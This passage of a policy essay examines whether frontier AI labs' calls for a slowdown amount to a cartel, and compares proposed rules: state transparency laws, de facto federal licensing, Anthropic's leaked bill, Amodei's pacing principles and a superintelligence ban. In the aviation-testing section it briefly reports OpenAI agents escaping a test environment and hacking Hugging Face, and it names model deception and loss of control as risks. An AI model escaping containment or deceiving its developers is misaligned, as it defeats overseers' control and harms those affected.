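Besides saving on research, the companies would probably have longer to earn back the large cost of training a model before a better one makes it hard to sell. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and about half as fast two years later. One explanation it offers is that a lab can charge a premium for a new capability only briefly, until competition and better technology push the price down. If rivals' next models arrived a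 year later, that premium would probably last longer. Investors might be relieved, since *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) uses the phrase "crack in the thesis" to describe the falling price of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies bill for.

A slowdown also protects whoever is ahead. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, law professor Barnett (2026) recalls that Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived. Barnett uses such cases to argue that digital monopolies don't last, but they also show how much a market leader could gain by preventing the next upset. AI companies are especially exposed if their customers can move to a rival with little expense or trouble. Doctorow thinks this is why a moratorium appeals to them.

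The example depends heavily on upgrades attracting no new customers. If upgrading brought each company 5 million extra customers, the $1 billion from those customers would pay for the upgrade, and the companies would gain nothing by agreeing not to upgrade. AI seems closer to this growing market than to a saturated one. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Doctorow would reply that growth doesn't help the labs because they lose money on every new customer, but the industry denies that they do.

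### When the public gains too

The example also leaves out safety. If slowing down makes a disaster less likely, the public gains when

*r* × *H* > *D*

where *r* is the reduction in the probability of the disaster, *H* is the harm it would do, and *D* is the value of the benefits that people have to wait for. In the example, *D* is the $3 billion a year that customers lose. For *H*, take $300 billion, which is in the range that Amodei gave for a botnet that took over the internet. The public breaks even if a year's slowdown makes the disaster one percentage point less likely. Here are two cases on either side of that line:

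| Reduction in the chance of disaster | Expected harm averted | Benefits delayed | Result for the public | Companies' extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $6bn | $3bn | $3bn gain | $2bn |
| 0.5 percentage points | $1.5bn | $3bn | $1.5bn loss | $2bn |

The companies make the same extra $2 billion in both cases, so a company that cared only about profit would sign the agreement either way. A company that cared only about the public would sign only if it expected the larger reduction. An outsider who doesn't know the size of the reduction therefore learns almost nothing about a company's motives from its willingness to slow down.

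(Some economists would count the companies' savings as a benefit to society. The net cost of the slowdown is then only $1 billion, and it needs to reduce the risk by just a third of a percentage point. Customers might not find this very comforting.)

Nobody knows these numbers to within a factor of ten. If you think AI could kill everyone, *H* is so large that almost any reduction in risk justifies a year's wait, but if you think a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, there isn't much risk to reduce. The benefits are hard to value too. Most of them would only be delayed, but a delay still harms a patient who needs a new drug this year. Some of the delayed benefits would also improve safety. A model that finds flaws in software helps people fix them, so postponing it could make some disasters more likely.

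### Keeping rivals out

A few companies stop gaining from a slowdown if another company carries on. Suppose a third company kept upgrading and took 6 million customers from each of A and B. A and B would then earn $0.8 billion each, less than they earned by racing. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the labs could form anything like OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production. Zuckerberg does not want to take part, and Hoffman thinks cutthroat competition comes naturally to tech executives.

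Open models, which anyone can download and run, are another problem for a would-be cartel. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best ones that run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier, and concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving. Within a year, a free model could be as good as its paid product. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run, as *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) explains. But a lab keeps that advantage only while it keeps improving its models.

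A profitable slowdown would therefore need some way to hold everyone else back. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), Doctorow argues that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and get protection from China, and that fear of superintelligence gives them a story that might achieve both. Safety rules could also hold back smaller rivals at home. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford the independent testing that Amodei wants. He compares it to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million spends half.

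Gomez offers two historical warnings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms as bond-rating agencies, without publishing criteria by which others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an antitrust waiver by arguing that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who sold and serviced them.

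These are worrying precedents, though Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere sells AI models. They are a stronger argument against closed lists of approved firms than against safety rules in general. A regulator could publish its criteria and let any competent evaluator qualify, or exempt developers below a certain size. At the frontier, an audit also costs very little compared with computing power. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A ten-person start-up couldn't match that with or without an audit. Badly designed rules would do more damage to companies slightly behind the frontier, such as Cohere and the developers of open models, which give customers a cheaper choice.

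### What Zack Kass said

Zack Kass, now an AI adviser, used to be OpenAI's head of go-to-market, roughly its head of sales. On 15 September 2026 he told a technology conference in Australia that the frontier companies "want to pass cartel-like policy". Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports the rest of the speech, which is less hostile to coordination than the headline suggests.

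Kass was talking mainly about open models. He predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would tell the public that these models are bad, and he objected because open models make AI cheaper and more widely available. He also considered a catastrophe very unlikely and asked his audience not to "buy into the hysteria". Yet in the same speech he said coordinated safety efforts were needed now, though he called this a very hard problem. He said the labs would take part because they are very unpopular and "need a win", and because they have found more risk in misaligned AI than they expected.

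Kass opposes rules that protect the big labs from competition but supports joint work on safety. Because of his old job, he is a better source on how OpenAI thinks about its market than on how dangerous its models are. He made a prediction about the companies' lobbying but gave no evidence of an agreement between them.

### Project Glasswing

A more concrete complaint concerns something Anthropic had already done. In April 2026 the company decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was very good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before models like it became common (Willison, 2026). Anthropic instead gave access to the members of a consortium called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase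 and the security company CrowdStrike, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to share what it learned with the whole industry.

Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, warns that the consortium could become a front for an illegal cartel. Google could use the model to secure its browser while smaller browser makers waited for access, and CrowdStrike got a similar head start over smaller security firms. It wasn't clear how Anthropic had decided who maintained critical infrastructure, and OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not included. Singh thinks a court might treat the exclusions as competitors jointly refusing to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se, meaning the court condemns it without examining its effects. The partners also share technical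 information in private, which could lead them to align their behaviour in the market.

Singh is surely right about the head start. The boycott argument is weaker, because a joint refusal to deal requires several companies to decide together whom to exclude. Anthropic's announcements describe it as choosing the members, and nothing in them suggests that Google or CrowdStrike had a veto. The concern about information sharing is better founded. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) confirms that the partners exchange "information and best practices", and Google is both a partner and a rival developer of frontier models. Exchanging details of software flaws is the mildest level of coordination, but exchanging product plans would go beyond that.

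Singh also suspects that the danger may be exaggerated. OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, and the large-scale harms it feared never came. But by June 2026 Glasswing's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, which is hard to dismiss as a marketing gimmick.

Access has also widened since Singh wrote. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including water and power companies. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams could apply for access through a verification programme, and the public could use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The price had fallen by 68% for a better model, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens and from $125 to $40 per million output tokens. A company that restricts supply to keep its price up doesn't usually do this.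 Still, early members kept their head start, and nobody outside Anthropic decided how long it should last. Singh proposes that companies ask the Justice Department to review such a consortium, including how long access stays exclusive and what information the partners may share.

### Are the labs behaving like a cartel?

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told the US antitrust agencies in 2026 that coordination among competitors isn't harmful in itself, and that the harm depends on whether they restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. An agreed pause would deliberately suppress innovation. But if the labs were already suppressing it successfully, there should be some sign of this in prices or products.

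Falling prices are evidence against a cartel. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI's David Roodman measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Overall, the cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

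Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a successful price cartel, but they don't rule one out. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the estimate isn't an average of the prices people pay, and customers who always buy the newest model may save much less. Prices also fall for reasons other than competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found declines of 5- to 10-fold a year, attributes them partly to better hardware and algorithms, and even a monopolist usually passes on some of its cost savings. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the decline comes from investors subsidising users. If much of it does, the labs have another reason to want a break from competing.

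Epoch AI's example also runs only to mid-2026, so it can't show the effects of an agreement made in August or September. An agreement to slow innovation might not affect the overall price trend for some time anyway, because older capabilities would keep getting cheaper. The steep early drop of 66% a quarter is a better indicator. It would be more suspicious if new capabilities began to hold their price for longer while costs kept falling elsewhere.

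The companies also kept releasing new models. By mid-November Epoch AI was testing Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which appeared after the September statements. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, up from 32.4% for the previous version. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored lower on that test but beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of business workflows. These results suggest close competition. They also count against a suggestion in EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* that a safety pause could be a convenient excuse for a plateau in performance, since performance had not plateaued. Even Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), a Chinese state-media article that accuses the Americans of protecting their dominance, complains that the same companies are accelerating in computing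 power and new models. That perhaps makes them look insincere, but it also suggests that any cartel among them is not restraining competition.

Labs plan models and computing contracts well ahead, so products released in the autumn partly reflect decisions made before the slowdown talks. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, but Anthropic's quarterly figures end less than three weeks after Amodei's essay.

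Concentration is the critics' strongest point. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and a small group can more easily reach an agreement and notice who breaks it. Barnett responds to worries about concentration mainly by arguing that AI developers usually have non-exclusive deals with several big technology platforms, which also compete with each other. This reasonably defends those partnerships, but it does little to answer the worry about a slowdown, which concerns deals between rival developers. The market could also become more concentrated without any agreement. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railroad era could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals.

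As of late 2026, there is decent evidence that the companies do not already have a working cartel, but much less evidence that they would not like one.

### Mixed motives

The labs' defenders can accept that a slowdown could be profitable, because a financial motive doesn't mean the danger is imaginary. A trucking company can support a lower speed limit both to save fuel and to keep its drivers alive. Similarly, the executives may be frightened of what they are building and also tired of paying for the race. Kass attributed both kinds of motive to the labs in a single speech.

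Actions that involve a sacrifice are more informative than endorsements, but they can still be ambiguous. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it is holding off on its share listing this year while it continues its safety efforts. The delay may be a real sacrifice, but a company unsure of investor demand could give the same explanation.

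An agreement could also take away most of the profit from coordinating. In the example, it could require A and B to each put the $1 billion they save into safety research. Each would then earn $1 billion a year, the same as when they raced, so they would no longer have a reason to sign just to cut research costs. Customers would still wait for their upgrades, but the extra $2 billion of safety research might reduce the risk further. If the labs still wanted to slow down on those terms, and left smaller rivals free to compete, it would be much harder to call them a cartel.

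## The case for binding public rules

Someone would still have to write the terms of such an agreement and check that the labs kept to them. The labs are badly placed to do this themselves, even if they are sincere. Suppose a company can earn $5 billion by releasing a model that raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would destroy the company, which is worth $200 billion, and do $2 trillion of damage to everyone else. The company's expected loss is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, so on average it gains $3 billion from the release. Everyone else's expected loss is $20 billion. The threat of lawsuits doesn't make the company bear that full loss, because it can't pay out more than it has.

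A government answers, however imperfectly, to the people who stand to lose the $20 billion. Unlike a pact, it can also bind companies that would never sign, which may well include Zuckerberg's, and it can demand internal documents and punish companies for hiding them. A company can appeal a government decision in court, whereas a private pact needn't give outsiders a hearing.

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company can report a problem but can't make the company fix it. Karpf also doubts that the industry can restrain itself, and observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share listing.

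### What state law already requires

Some binding rules already exist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

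Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

All three are mainly transparency laws. Each company writes its own framework, so a company with a lax one can still comply, and no state official has to approve a model before release.

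### Licensing without a licensing law

The federal government has gone further than the states, but without passing a law. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order to set up a "voluntary framework" for federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

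On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally stop sensitive technology from leaving the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

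If so, it is licensing without most of the features that make licensing useful. An applicant for an ordinary licence knows what it has to show, roughly how long the decision will take and where it can appeal. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

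In 2026, the alternative to a federal licensing law was officials deciding privately, case by case, which models could be released. This changes the argument about regulation considerably, because people who oppose such a law usually assume the alternative is a free market.

### Testing models like aircraft

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, proposes treating frontier models roughly like new aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they can carry passengers. A developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit it to a qualified third party, either a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would look for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would then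 decide, based on the results, whether to block the model or reverse its release.

The analogy to aircraft is weak in two ways. Nobody can test whether a model will deceive its developers as reliably as engineers can test whether a wing will hold. A model can also do harm before release, unlike an aircraft in a hangar. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped from a test environment. A check just before release can come too late to prevent that kind of accident.

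### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill turned the June proposal into legislative language and disappointed many people who had liked the proposal.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that only a federal judge could order the block, after the Commerce Department had argued for it, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.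 Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The two bills define a catastrophe in almost the same way, and PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But the House bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model in an emergency. The Secretary could act the same day a credible warning arrived, while under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available until a judge was persuaded to intervene.

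Hashim (2026) sets out the other complaints in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under that draft, the court would not have to defer to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. (A judge who has just heard evidence of an imminent catastrophe will probably consider that harm anyway, though the company's lawyers would surely point out the omission.) Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress.

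Both bills would also preempt state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the nonprofits behind the July employee statement, thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

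Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", TechSpot reports. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's statement but isn't satisfied with it, arguing that when a company gives lawmakers a draft, they will take it as what the company is asking for.

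### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for considerably more. The second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 30 November, outlines a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei builds it on five principles:

1. Risk assessments. A company assesses a new frontier model whenever it starts training it or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
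2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test the models. The government can block releases, and also training and internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company has to let them in, with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit on AI that improves AI. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company can't use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
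5. Pacing. An agency stops companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit, the least familiar of these, makes a lab wait before using a much better model to build the next one. If a lab finishes such a model on 1 March and the wait is 90 days, it can sell the model immediately, but its researchers have to keep working with the old one until 30 May. Because their work continues, the wait initially delays progress by less than 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions. Anthropic has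 adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about the fifth principle. Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that a lab may use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap slows a careful lab as much as a careless one. Lifland prefers the cap because it is easier to enforce. If a lab has 100,000 chips and the cap is 40%, a regulator has to check whether more than 40,000 are used for research. Under a threshold, the regulator has to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The company will dispute this, and risk assessment isn't yet advanced enough to settle the dispute.

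Parekh (2026) points out in an investor's newsletter, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. An agency could stop a training run without having to show that disaster was imminent, as the October draft would have required it to do. Amodei also changed his position on preemption. He writes that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

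Publishing an essay takes much less effort than passing a bill, and Anthropic has yet to show that it would lobby for the stronger version. But Anthropic went well beyond what its main rival, OpenAI, offered. Altman and Brockman published their own essay a few hours later, calling for shared limits on AI capability. According to Parekh, they named no role for the government and no means of enforcement.

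### The Sanders and Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 3 September, according to MeriTalk. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has clear rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them.

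The bill's definition of superintelligence is too unclear for a law with 20-year sentences. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably qualify if the comparison is with an average person, but may not if it is with the best human experts in each field. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The same article reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

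Here is how the main designs compare:

| Design | Who decides | What triggers action | What can follow | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Companies write their frameworks; the states enforce | A missing framework, report or (in Illinois) audit | Mainly fines | SB 53 in force; the others start in January 2027 |
| Aviation-style testing | The government, after third-party tests | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Blocked or reversed release | Company proposal |
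| Anthropic's leaked bill | A federal court | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1bn | Court order against the model | Draft; Anthropic promised revisions |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk on a similar scale | Emergency suspension or limits | Introduced, not passed |
| Amodei's five principles | A qualified agency | Unacceptable risk, or capability ahead of safety | Blocked release, training or internal use | Outline only |
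| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency | Superintelligence, or advanced development during the pause | Prison; dissolution of the company | Introduced, not passed |

None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the ban's support was unclear and its full text wasn't out when Sanders announced it. Both bills lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats then take control of both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

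The states may move sooner. In December 2026, California Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would directly limit the speed of AI development. From April 2027, the largest developers could use only a set share of their computing power for frontier research, and would have to wait before using a new model for that research. The bill leaves the share and the waiting period blank for now. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it might optimistically gain an extra year.

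### Asking a court to stop development

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for legislators. On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reports that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

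Four of these companies therefore face one lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for refusing to stop. In both cases, the plaintiffs rely on public statements by the companies' executives.

The nonprofits' suit has some of the advantages of public control. A court can compel evidence, its orders bind companies that would rather not cooperate, and the losing side can appeal. But a judge who ruled for the nonprofits would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, what research the companies may continue and who checks that they obey. Those are a regulator's decisions, and a court lacks a regulator's staff. Nor does an executive's warning that AI could be catastrophic establish that selling it is an unfair business practice. The suit may achieve more by getting internal documents into evidence than by winning the order the nonprofits want.

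### Who writes the rules?

AI companies have helped write much of the regulation meant to control them. ARI counts blueprints for federal legislation from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. When the actual bill leaked, critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had written rules too weak to constrain it.

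Both would be regulatory capture, but they need different remedies. Strict rules need an exemption for small rivals, which RAISE provides through its revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that invest substantially in AI research, according to a release from Obernolte's office. Weak rules need someone outside the industry who can tighten them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, worries that unlicensed auditors will compete by being cheap and undemanding. If one auditor charges $2 million and takes three months, and another charges $500,000 and takes a week, a company in a hurry will hire the second. The White House accord has the same weakness, since each company picks its own auditor. A regulator could license the auditors and assign them to companies.

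The legislative process also gives critics a text to challenge. Anthropic's draft was confidential until it leaked, and within days Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Congress can't pass a secret bill, whereas rivals could sign a private pact without ever publishing the terms.

### Political misuse

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against a company it dislikes. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious executive branch, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than a government too weak to enforce them against everyone. This fear is easy to understand after the events of June, since a few weeks off the market can be very expensive when rivals release new models every few months.

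Amodei's answer is to limit the power. In his June essay, he confines it to the four kinds of risk and asks for protection against favouritism, and in his November essay he calls for a well-defined administrative process. The leaked bill offers the strongest protection because a judge decides everything afresh, but this also makes it slow in an emergency. A compromise law could let an agency suspend a model for a short period, such as ten days, and then require the agency to convince a court that the suspension is justified.

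Lifland doesn't think any procedure can remove the contested judgement calls. He sees "many huge problems" with a government power to block models but supports it because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. The objection applies at least as much to the present arrangement as to a new statute. The administration took two models off the market in June without any law written for the purpose, and a statute with published criteria would at least give a company standards to cite in court. Still, a statute that covered training runs would give every future president a stronger tool than export controls.

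### Expertise and speed

Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, which Amodei gives as one reason regulation can be both burdensome and ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) sees a related problem in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose most important obligations, including tests for severe risks, depend on things that must be in place first. The framework does call for strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models.

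*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests building that capacity partly outside the government. Developers would register their frontier models, so that officials at least knew which models existed. In a "regulatory market", the government would also license private regulators, set the outcomes they must achieve and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. Private regulators could pay enough to hire good engineers. But they would have the same incentive to be lenient as Bullock's auditors, so the government would still need enough expertise to notice when one was doing a bad job.

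SB 27 shows how easily the details can go wrong, even with expert advice. Its waiting period covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Lifland and colleagues think a new model just below that threshold could already be better than the older, larger models a lab would otherwise have to use, so a lab could comply while hardly slowing down. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power, and independent checks of the figures wouldn't begin until October 2028.

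Those dates show how slow legislation is. Amodei compares policymakers to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Illinois's audits start in 2028, and SB 27's limits would start in April 2027 at the earliest, while Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for AI that matches the best human AI researchers all fall in 2027. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the signatories ask the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately, with independent verification. They don't see this as a replacement for government action, but they say AI will probably advance faster than governments can respond.

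This is a good argument for voluntary steps in the meantime, but it applies mostly to legislatures. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market within about two weeks of Trump's executive order because it already had the legal power. A law can give an agency that kind of power in advance and let it adjust the details. For example, Amodei's waiting period allows the agency to extend it. The leaked bill, by contrast, would have required Congress to vote again each time the rules fell behind the technology.

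## The case for public ownership and publicly provided AI

Testing and licensing laws leave frontier AI in private hands. Some people want to go further, and change who owns the technology or whom its owners have to serve. There are four main proposals:

1. Utility-style duties. Companies keep their models and data centres but have to serve all customers on fair terms, as railroads and phone companies do.
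2. A public option. The government builds its own AI and offers it alongside the private kind, much as public libraries coexist with bookshops.
3. Nationalisation. The state takes over the leading developers, or merges their work into one state-led project.
4. An international laboratory. Several governments build frontier AI together, as European countries do particle physics at CERN, near Geneva.

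Utility duties and public options are mainly meant to weaken the market power of a few companies. A national or international project could put the speed of development directly under public control, but only by creating an organisation more powerful than any existing lab.

### Rules borrowed from the railroads

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In the paper's example, ChatGPT is an application that runs on an OpenAI model, in Microsoft's data centres, on chips that Nvidia designs. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud. Narechania and Sitaraman think this structure is stable enough to regulate even though the models keep changing. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust lawsuits,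 which usually come after the damage is done.

A company that controls one layer can use it to win another. Say a lab charges a coding start-up $15 a month per user for access to a model that costs the lab $5 to provide. The start-up spends another $6 per user on its own software and support, so its total cost is $21. The lab also sells its own coding app for $18, with the same $6 of other costs, and earns $7 per user. At that price the start-up would lose $3 per user, so it could go out of business even if its app were better.

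Structural separation prevents this by keeping the lab out of the coding business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 similarly barred American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman most favor separating cloud computing from the layers above it, which would require Google to split its cloud business from Google DeepMind. The rule is drastic but fairly easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether a company is in a forbidden business.

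Non-discrimination rules let the lab keep its app but require it to treat the start-up and its own app alike. If both had to pay $15 for the model, the lab's app would also lose $3 per user at a price of $18. These rules are harder to police, because the lab can favour its own app in less visible ways, such as by giving it faster responses. Regulators can also cap prices or require interoperability, which makes it cheaper to switch supplier. Phone companies, for instance, had to let customers keep their numbers when they moved to a rival.

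A more recent proposal applies non-discrimination to the models themselves. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”* describes a plan by Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group on market regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take nearly 90% of the revenue from selling access to models, and they compete with many of their customers. A neutrality rule would forbid unreasonable discrimination among similar customers in access, speed, cost and quality. Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a coding start-up that lost its access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy it.

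The Windsurf case shows both the power these companies have and why the neutrality rule needs exceptions. A lab has an understandable reason not to supply a company that its main rival is about to own. Safety creates harder cases. A neutrality rule might have given the smaller browser makers outside Project Glasswing the same access as Google, which would partly answer Singh's complaint. But it could also have made withholding a dangerous model from anyone legally risky. The rule allows "limited exceptions", and much would depend on how regulators wrote them.

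### A public option

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) is the Accelerator's fullest argument for government-built AI. It uses "public AI" to mean both regulating private companies like utilities and having the government own and run its own data centres, data and models. The public systems would exist alongside private ones.

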